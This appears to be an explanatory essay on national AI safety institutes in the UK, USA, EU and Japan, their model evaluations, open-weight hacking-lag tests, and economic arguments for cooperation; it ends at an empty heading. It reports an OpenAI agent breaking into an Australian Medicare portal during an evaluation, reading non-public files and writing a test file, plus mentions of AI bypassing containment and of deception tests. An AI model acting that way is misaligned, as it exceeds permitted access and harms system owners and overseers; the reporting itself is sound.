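# National AI safety institutes in the UK, USA, EU and Japan, and why like-minded countries cooperate against common AI threats

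## What an AI safety institute is and how the first ones appeared

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI models for a government. The United Kingdom launched the first one in November 2023. The United States announced its own the same week, and Japan and the European Union followed early in 2024. The four bodies differ in size, legal standing and political oversight, and only one of them has the power to order an AI company to do anything.

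The institutes share methods, run tests together and describe the dangers of AI in much the same words, which is a little surprising because their publics read different newspapers in different languages. Their agreement has limits because their governments also compete, above all over who may test a new American model first.

### Frontier models and evaluations

AI models are computer programs whose behaviour comes from training. A developer feeds the program huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its output is good. A general-purpose model trained this way can write software, answer questions about chemistry, translate a contract or operate other programs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer are, so a government that wants to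 understand frontier models has to keep testing new ones.

Developers do not program the abilities of such a model one by one, so nobody has a full list of them at the start. Testers find out through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. To measure ability, testers might give the model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. To measure tendency, they might put it in a situation where deceiving its operator would give it an advantage, and watch whether it does so. They also attack the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from giving harmful help.

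Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, compared the hacking abilities of closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers, with those of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A security ministry can use this gap to estimate roughly how long a dangerous skill will be available only behind a company's safeguards.

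Evaluations can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but they can't reliably show that it is unable to, because it may have failed only because the testers prompted it badly. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British body, acknowledged this weakness. It listed testers' underestimation of models among the problems to research, and said that the institute would not declare any system "safe".

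### Why governments wanted their own testers

The founding paper gave several reasons for not leaving testing to developers, who already tested their models in 2023 and knew them better than any civil servant did. Companies' tests followed no common standard. Most were done in-house, where no outsider could check the results, and the companies had a commercial interest in good results. Ministers also had to make policy on a technology they did not understand well enough.

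The paper's best argument is that some safety tests require classified knowledge. To test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a good examiner needs to know which steps stop people from succeeding, and some of that knowledge is classified. The government can't simply give it to a company, but it can hire people with security clearance to write the test.

One of these reasons is weaker now than in 2023, when the paper could say that only a few private organisations evaluated the most advanced systems. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AI safety non-profits around the world have since adopted the British institute's testing tools. A government is therefore no longer the only conceivable outside examiner. The argument from secrets still holds, because few companies would give a stranger a model with weakened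 safeguards. American developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed under agreements that NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described in May, and the testing can take place in classified settings.

Independence is harder to claim, because a public body is free of commercial pressure but still answers to political superiors. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the American institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Critics feared that the institute might soften its findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money.

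### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The British AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the institute, according to *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter article from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the last of these changes on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from his science secretary, Donelan (2023), to a House of Lords committee. The institute formally launched on 2 November. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named the United States, Singapore and the company Google DeepMind among the partners who had already signed up.

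That date was the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU took part. The British hosts published the agreed text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It is short, and countries refer back to it in most of their later cooperation.

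The declaration warns of serious danger if people deliberately misuse a frontier model or lose control of one that does not behave as intended. It highlights the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, adds that frontier systems may amplify disinformation, and warns of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It argues that countries should deal with the risks together because many of them are international by nature.

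The signatories made modest commitments. They would identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop domestic policies that might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Each government was also to build up its own public-sector expertise, a commitment that an AI safety institute fulfils. No country gave up any freedom of action, which probably helps explain how China, the United States and Saudi Arabia could all sign.

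The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a joint scientific assessment of what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. The British government asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, with a panel of advisers from the participating countries and a secretariat inside the new institute.

The US, Japan and the EU set up their own bodies around the time of the summit and in the months after it. The American government placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office around the same time, with a unit dedicated to safety, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. By April 2024 the EU and the US had agreed that their new bodies would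 develop evaluation tools together.

At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It focused on the daily work of institutes, whereas the Bletchley text had focused on risks. The signatories listed steps they might take: sharing information about models' capabilities and limitations, monitoring harms and incidents, exchanging or jointly writing tests, and making their technical methods compatible. They also said they aimed to form an international network, which their institutes launched that November. The statement is non-binding and repeatedly uses "may" and "where appropriate". Still, exchanging tests requires much more trust between governments than agreeing about dangers does.

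### The four bodies

Three of the four institutes have changed both their name and their institutional setting, or share a name with another body, so it helps to see them side by side.

| | UK | USA | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name now | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | AI Office | Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) |
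| Earlier names | AI Safety Institute, until February 2025 | US AI Safety Institute, until June 2025; then Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), until 2026 | None | None |
| Host | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; move to the Cabinet Office announced in July 2026 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency |
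| Year of founding | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Main task | Testing frontier models before and after release; research on risks and remedies | Testing models for national security risks; voluntary standards; assessing foreign models | Supervising general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | Guidance and methods for evaluating AI safety |
| Can it compel a developer to cooperate? | No | No | Yes, under the AI Act | No |

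At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the British minister Peter Kyle replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the UK institute's name. The UK government said the new name would reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Four months later, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also dropped "Safety" from the US institute's name. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

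The latest American name appears to follow from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre's work has changed less than its name. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly the same as the Lutnick list of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and the same page still carries the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 under the name CAISI.

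In an administrative move, the British government broke up the science department and assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, close to the Prime Minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI's description of itself still names the old department.

### Institute and regulator

An AI safety institute, in the narrow sense, tests AI systems and gives advice, whereas a regulator is a public body with legal power to demand something of a company and penalise it for refusing. The Associated Press draws a useful comparison with car safety, where the American road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The British, American and Japanese bodies do something like the crash tests for AI, but none of them can block a model's release or require a developer to provide one for testing.

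The British founding paper stated that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. AISI therefore relies on pre-deployment access, a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before its release. Developers have reason to grant it because testing can find vulnerabilities before their customers do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's early tests with finding dozens. But developers can withdraw their permission, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety.

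The American arrangement is voluntary too, including the framework for testing frontier models that the White House finalised in August 2026 but did not publish, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). No law establishes the centre, so an administration can redirect it much as it has renamed it. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

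The EU's AI Office is both a safety institute and a regulator. Its technical staff study and evaluate models, and it takes part in the institutes' joint work. It also supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. It applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, including American developers with no office in Europe.

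International texts use broad wording to include this hybrid. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), which accompanied the Seoul statement, supports safety institutes and other institutions "including supervisory bodies". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its founding members as institutes and "government mandated offices". "AI safety institute" is a convenient name for all four, but three of them work with the industry by its consent, while the fourth supervises it. Meetings among them can be awkward, since one of CAISI's official tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

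### Like-minded countries and information ecosystems

Diplomats use "like-minded countries" loosely, but here it means states whose alliances, legal traditions and political values make them willing to share sensitive information. China and the United Arab Emirates both signed at the Bletchley summit, but neither signed the Seoul statement on exchanging tests and information about models. All the Seoul signatories had also been at Bletchley. Evidently, many more states fear AI's dangers than are willing to share their evidence with one another. The smaller group is not just a military alliance, since Singapore belongs to it without having a defence treaty with the United States.

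A country's information ecosystem is the set of languages, news outlets, platforms and expert channels through which its public and government learn about the world. The public and the government can draw on very different parts of it. Newspaper readers in Osaka and Manchester may see quite different stories about AI in the same week, while their governments' advisers may have read the same International AI Safety Report, or a test result that one institute shared with another.

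## Why governments gain from facing AI threats together

Two governments can fear the same danger and still each wait for the other to deal with it. Signing a declaration costs almost nothing, but testing a model takes money and skilled people, and delaying one may make a country's companies lose their lead. Governments take such steps together when each expects to gain more than it gives up. Economists have studied this problem for decades in cases such as polio and the ozone layer, and much of their work applies to AI.

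### Why the threats are common

Many governments use the same few models. By September 2025, OpenAI alone had partnerships with the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Greece, Estonia, the UK and the USA, according to a ministerial briefing from Australia's Department of Finance (2025). A serious flaw in one company's model could therefore cause problems for several governments at once.

Countries with no frontier AI developer of their own still have to deal with threats from models built abroad. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Two days later Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), published information on what such models meant for security, and by the end of the month it had published a second assessment for Australian organisations (ASD 2026).

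Open-weight models spread the danger further because nobody can recall them. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, repair the safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do any of this, and anyone can remove the safeguards and run a copy on a private computer in any country.

The remaining protection is time, because the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures this lag for hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while the hardest usually need deep expertise. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

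AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where a hacker has to complete a long chain of steps. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on that network as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, which sets the upper end of AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer exercises, and the networks had no defenders. The testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

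Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they tried again. The runs were also very cheap. A full-length run on a network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

A lag of a few months matters when abilities grow this fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend in April, and it is unclear whether open-weight developers will match that jump as quickly. Early evidence came in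 July, when the British and American institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models.

The AI Security Institute has cited outside data that put the gap between closed models and downloadable ones at four to eight months for AI abilities in general, so hacking does not seem to be a special case. A hospital in Leeds and a bank in Osaka have the same time to prepare, because a downloadable model becomes available in both places on the same day.

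### An accidental break-in

AI systems can also attack across borders without anyone ordering them to. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages released to parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body and moved on to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got in, read non-public files and created a small test file on the server.

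An OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian public health website did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the site exists to publish non-sensitive statistics. But this was apparently the first time an AI agent had broken into a government's website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

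OpenAI, a Californian company, knew about a security hole in an Australian government server at least four weeks before the Australian government did. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the break-in. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

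That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed the European Commission about hacking incidents, SBS reported. The companies seem to have largely determined which governments heard about an incident and how soon.

### How efforts add up

A public good benefits everyone once it exists, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one country's use of it leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. A company pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so it tends to spend too little. Governments are also tempted to free-ride, which means benefiting from other countries' spending instead of contributing their own.

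Within a country, the state can tax people to pay for a public good. The economist Scott Barrett points out that no world government can do this to states, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). An agreement between states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even though nobody can force them to.

How bad free riding gets depends on how countries' efforts combine. The traditional assumption was that they add up, so if country *i* contributes *x*ᵢ, everyone enjoys the total, *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) analysed two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only the smallest contribution, *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest, *X* = max(*x*₁,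 …, *x*ₙ), as when many people search for a single prize.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* has a chapter on each of these classes. The older examples in the table come from the book, as reported in a review of the same title (Anomaly, 2009). Where to place the AI examples is a judgement, and some fit only loosely.

| Rule | Older example | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot | A missile system to divert an asteroid | A method for testing models |
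| Sum of efforts | Halting the loss of the ozone layer | Warnings about incidents |
| Weakest link | Eradicating polio | Developers' safeguards |

Test methods are mostly a best-shot good, meaning that the benefit to everyone depends on the best single effort. Once one institute has a sound way to check whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a worse method adds little. Each country can therefore hope that another will do the work, and Hirshleifer showed that best-shot goods are more severely undersupplied than goods for which everyone's efforts add up.

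Sometimes, though, a single country has enough resources and enough to gain that it will supply a shared good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues call such states a "privileged group". Britain has come close to this role with its testing tools, which non-profits around the world have adopted. Test methods are not purely a "best-shot" good, where only the strongest single effort counts, because independent tests can reveal each other's errors.

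Each government sees only some of what happens on its own networks, so each incident report usually adds to what they collectively know. For a vulnerability in a particular server, however, one timely warning to the right person is enough. Australia needed only the Medicare email, but it came late and went to the wrong inbox.

Safeguards are a weakest-link good because a criminal can pick the least guarded model that can do the job. A model too weak to break into anything does little harm even without safeguards. The open-weight lag is therefore roughly how long it takes poorly guarded models to become able to do what only well-guarded ones could do before.

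Hirshleifer's result for weakest-link goods is more encouraging. Nobody can expect others to make up for a missing link, so people are less tempted to leave the work to others. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their part. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. They argue that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, and their experiments strongly confirmed that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

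This result gives little reassurance about AI safeguards, because it assumes that everyone wants the good to much the same degree. But open-weight models have advantages for those who release and use them. A hospital can run one without sending data to the developer, and researchers can study its inner workings. The leading open-weight models in AISI's tests came from Chinese companies, and China did not join the Seoul statement on sharing tests. However well the like-minded countries work together, they can't supply this good alone, but they can make better use of the months before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

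Shared tests may also help with the problem that nobody knows how strong safeguards have to be. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports experiments in which a group got a benefit only if its contributions reached a threshold. Not knowing the threshold was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule, because others could not compensate for one person's low contribution. If several governments accept the same test, developers at least have a common target. Negotiations between states differ greatly from a laboratory game, but the mechanism is plausible.

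### Sharing the cost of a test facility

Suppose, for illustration, that a test facility costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of four countries. A country that built it alone would lose 6, so none would build it. But the facility is worth 16 to the four countries together, and if they split the cost equally, each pays 2.5 and gains 1.5.

A country would do better still if the other three paid for the facility. Those three would each pay about 3.33 and still come out ahead by 0.67, while the country that stayed out would gain the full 4. But if a second country left, the remaining two would each have to pay 5 for something worth 4 to them, so they would give up the project. The arrangement that lasts therefore has three members, because none of them can leave without ending the project and the fourth has no reason to join.

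Theorists of environmental treaties look for stable coalitions. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that a coalition is stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Such a coalition can easily be smaller than the group that benefits.

Barrett argues in his 2006 chapter that differences among countries make public goods easier to supply. If one of the four valued the facility at 11, it would build it alone and gain 1, and the others would get their 4 without paying. A rich country that fears AI-assisted attacks more than its neighbours do, or has more of the likely targets, may rationally pay for everyone.

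### Clubs of states

The calculation changes again if members can keep the results to themselves. A country that stays out then gets nothing instead of 4, while joining still brings 1.5, so all four countries join. Economists call results like these a club good, because one member's use leaves no less for the others and members can exclude outsiders. Academic journals are another example.

AI safety institutes can share much of their work either publicly or only with trusted partners. A published test method is a public good, but governments will show an unpatched flaw in a model, or the classified part of a biological weapons test, only to partners they trust. Safety research can also be hard to separate from research that makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues give as another reason to keep some work within a trusted group. For example, a good set of hacking tasks could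 also be used to train a model to hack better.

The best-known proposal for a club of this sort comes from climate policy. *Earth stewardship* recounts that the economist William Nordhaus suggested countries in a climate agreement give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had already used trade in a similar way. Once enough countries had signed, it imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply, which made staying out expensive. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could benefit from those countries' emissions cuts without making their own.

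Barrett attributes the two treaties' different outcomes to their different incentives. Anomaly finds this plausible but incomplete, because the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had fairly cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. The objection matters for AI because exchanging test methods is cheap, like replacing a refrigerant, but holding back a frontier model may cost a company a great deal of revenue. A club would need to offer its members much more to make that worthwhile.

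According to *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, countries need incentives to make a deep commitment when they join a club, to stay in it, and to comply. The Seoul statement is easy to join and comply with, partly because it requires so little.

### A game of restraint

Sometimes a government has to exercise restraint rather than spend money, for example by asking its developers to delay a model with strong hacking skills until defenders have had time to prepare. Its choice then depends on what it expects the other side to do.

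The following figures, again illustrative, are one country's payoffs in a game with one partner. The partner faces the same ones.

| | Partner holds back | Partner races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 2 |

If both countries hold back, both are safer and each gets 4. If only one races, it wins some customers but must live with the danger it has released, so it gets 3. The other faces the same danger without winning any customers, and gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

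Let *p* be the country's estimate of the probability that its partner will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3. A government that puts the chance of its partner's restraint at 60% therefore does better on average by racing. Both governments would prefer mutual restraint, but they can fail to reach it only because they doubt each other. Game theorists call this a coordination problem.

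If the commercial prize for racing alone grows, the payoff of 3 might rise to 5. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Holding back would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If states play it only once and have no authority above them, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good" (Barrett 1999).

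Testing and information-sharing have quite different effects in the two games. In the coordination problem, they can be enough on their own to produce cooperation. Suppose a country puts the chance of its partner's restraint at 0.5. Holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. A joint test then shows that the partner's safeguards are in place, and the country raises its estimate to 0.8. Holding back is now worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it holds back. A test can also show that the partner's safeguards are inadequate, and end cooperation that depended on the country not knowing this.

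In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't stop a country from racing. Even if it is certain that its partner will hold back, racing yields 5 and holding back yields only 4, so the payoffs have to change. If a country caught racing lost benefits worth 2, such as early warnings and shared tests, its 5 would fall back to 3 and the game would again be a coordination problem. The club idea works this way, and it needs testers who can tell which countries have raced.

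*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that even linking a public good to trade creates a coordination game at best. Countries can still fail to supply the good if each expects the others not to contribute.

Restraint can also become worthwhile when countries face the same choice repeatedly and each stops cooperating after it catches the other racing. With the higher prize of 5, a country that races gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, whereas restraint would have brought 4 each time. If future rounds are weighted by how likely they are to happen, restraint does at least as well as racing when the chance of another round is at least 1/3. If the partner needs two rounds to notice, the racer gets 5 twice, and the required chance rises to about 0.58. Regular testing can make cheating less attractive by speeding up detection.

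*Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models two countries that each offer to match the other's emission cuts, and finds that these offers are "cheap talk" if both countries are free to go back on them. Non-binding texts like those from Bletchley and Seoul can help governments settle on a common approach in a coordination problem, but they would do little for governments in a prisoner's dilemma.

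### Why trust makes cooperation cheaper

Like-minded countries can cooperate more easily even with the same payoffs, because they start with a higher *p*. A government that has shared intelligence or defence plans with a partner for decades may put the chance that the partner will hold back at 0.9 without inspecting anything first. Holding back is then worth 3.6, against 2.9 for racing.

Two wary governments could also agree to mutual restraint, but they would need inspections. If inspections reduced each side's payoff by 0.5, mutual restraint would be worth 3.5 to each instead of 4, which is still better than if both raced. Trust is therefore worth 0.5 to each side in this example, and probably more in practice, because inspection also gives away secrets. To show another state that a model's safeguards against biological weapons work, a government may have to reveal which questions the safeguards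 block.

Trust also makes it easier for one country to go first. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) analyses softer versions of the weakest-link and best-shot rules, in which the smallest or largest effort, respectively, counts most but the others also count. Under both, the right institutions lead countries to cooperate more than they would separately. The paper shows that these arrangements can hold without anyone to enforce them in the weakest-link version.

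However, high trust can be misplaced or lost. A British official who fully trusts her colleagues at the American institute may still be unsure what the White House will let them share next year.

### Free riders and rivals

Free riding seems to be less of a threat to the institutes than the theory of best-shot goods suggests. A government can download another country's test for free, but it still needs people who can run it on a new model and judge the result. Those people also advise ministers and help to protect the country's own networks. Much of a government's spending on an institute therefore benefits that government directly, and it would have reason to spend that money even if its partners contributed nothing.

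A fairer complaint is about how to share the burden. If AI safety benefits every country, perhaps every country should contribute, including those that only buy models from abroad. Blomquist and colleagues warn that sharing responsibility this broadly must not make the leading developers and the states that host them less accountable. They also worry that safety requirements could hinder poorer countries' development. In the Medicare case, the work fell to Australian staff, who spent days confirming and closing a security hole that an American company's agent had exploited.

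The idea of a public good can also be stretched too far. Anomaly criticises Barrett for counting a ban on therapeutic cloning as a global public good, since many people either have no opinion on such a ban or don't want it. He asks writers to separate what people everywhere want from what they should want according to some moral theory. Almost every government wants fewer AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, but governments agree much less about whether developers should be free to release open-weight models. The four governments see similar benefits in cooperation only to the extent that they hold similar beliefs about the threats. Their common fears, and how officials with different media came to hold them, therefore matter to the economics.

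Commercial rivalry is the more serious problem, because it raises the payoff for racing from 3 towards 5. The open-weight lag makes it worse. If rivals are four to seven months behind and keep up their pace, a country that pauses alone for half a year may lose most of its lead. An American official could accept every argument for restraint and still conclude that it makes no sense unless China also holds back.

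The four governments are less evenly matched in this game than they appear in the table. The closed models that AISI names in its comparison are all American. Britain, Japan and the EU have much less frontier development to hold back, so they can't offer Washington much restraint in return for its own. They can offer tests, staff and early warnings, so the shared facility calculation fits their situation better than the game of restraint does. But a British test of an American model is only useful if Britain can get access to the model, and that access came into dispute in 2026.

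## How countries with different media and languages come to fear the same things

British, American, Japanese and European officials largely fear the same dangers from AI, although their voters get news in different languages and from different companies, and trust it to very different degrees.

### Where each public gets its news

The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys news habits online every year, and its *Digital News Report 2025* covered nearly 97,000 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. In Germany 45% said they trusted most news most of the time, compared with 39% in Japan, 35% in the UK, 30% in the USA and 29% in France. Trust varies even more across the EU as a whole, from 67% in Finland to 22% in Greece and Hungary. With 24 official languages, the EU has no single news audience like Britain's or Japan's.

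Trust in news in Japan rose to 41% in 2026, above the global average of 37%, according to the Reuters Institute's *Japan* (2026). NHK, the public broadcaster, is the most trusted source in the survey. Japanese newspapers still had a daily circulation of 24 million copies in October 2025, despite a 6.6% fall in a year, and the Yomiuri Shimbun accounts for nearly 6 million of them. Online, many people get their news from Yahoo! or from LINE, the country's dominant messaging app, both of which carry other outlets' articles alongside their own.

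The BBC holds a similar place in Britain, but no broadcaster does in the United States. In 2025, for the first time, more Americans told the institute that they got news from social media and video platforms (54%) than from television (50%).

Foreign influence campaigns reach people in all these places and are adapted to each audience. In 2022 EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit, exposed a Russian operation called Doppelganger, whose operators copied the websites of Bild, The Guardian and other outlets and filled the copies with invented articles. They later did the same to The Washington Post. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for one candidate.

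The Japanese evidence is less direct. The newspaper Nikkei found that videos by anonymous creators drew 55% of all views of election-related videos during the 2026 general election. The Reuters Institute cites this as a sign of how hard it is to detect foreign operations, but the anonymous creators may be Japanese voters who want privacy. Japan's language probably used to give it some protection because few foreign propagandists could write natural Japanese, but language models can now write it for them.

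### How worried each public is

*How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In the first half of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 adults outside the USA, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with roughly four in ten people in Britain and fewer than a third in Japan and Germany. South Korea had the lowest figure, 16%.

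About half the adults in Japan and Germany said they had heard or read a lot about AI, roughly as many as in the USA, so ignorance doesn't explain why people there are calm. Pew's question is also broad, so someone who worries about losing a translation job and someone who worries about engineered viruses give the same answer.

Official policy does not follow these figures. Japan's government signed both the Bletchley and the Seoul texts, although its public is among the least worried in the survey. The American public is among the most worried, yet President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). If officials in the four places hold similar fears, voters are probably not the source.

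### How officials come to share a list

Specialists read much more foreign material than the public does. Nikkei, the Japanese business newspaper, owns the Financial Times in London. AI researchers everywhere publish in English, so a civil servant who covers AI in Tokyo or Brussels has to read English.

The International AI Safety Report summarises that published research for governments. About a hundred experts worked on each of the first two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments and several international bodies. The report sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and manipulation, while malfunctions include loss of control. Officials in some 30 countries therefore start from the same categories of danger.

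A House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control told members of Britain's upper house that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. As signs of change, it cited the international report, which described "rudimentary versions" of some of the necessary abilities, and AISI's December 2025 finding that some of these abilities were improving. A peer would naturally count these as two separate sources, but they are closely connected because AISI houses the international report's secretariat.

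The stated aim of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, is to promote "a shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public". Test results can also prompt a government to act quickly. After AISI reported on the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two British ministers told businesses in an open letter to treat cybersecurity as a "board-level priority". According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, AISI ran the tests under controlled conditions and gave the model explicit instructions and access.

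Developers have been a source of these shared fears from the start. AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of three companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them".

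AI incidents get the attention of people who never read technical reports. On 4 September 2026 the House of Commons science committee wrote to a minister about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the letter, which the UK Parliament published, the committee asked what the government was doing to stop AI systems from bypassing containment, and whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough. Twelve days later a coalition of American groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate about "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents". The letter, from ARI (2026) and others, called for binding standards and independent audits. Its signatories included specialists in AI risk, Consumer Reports, which tests household products, and the Institute for Family Studies. British legislators and American groups thus raised similar concerns within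 a fortnight, after the same summer's events.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

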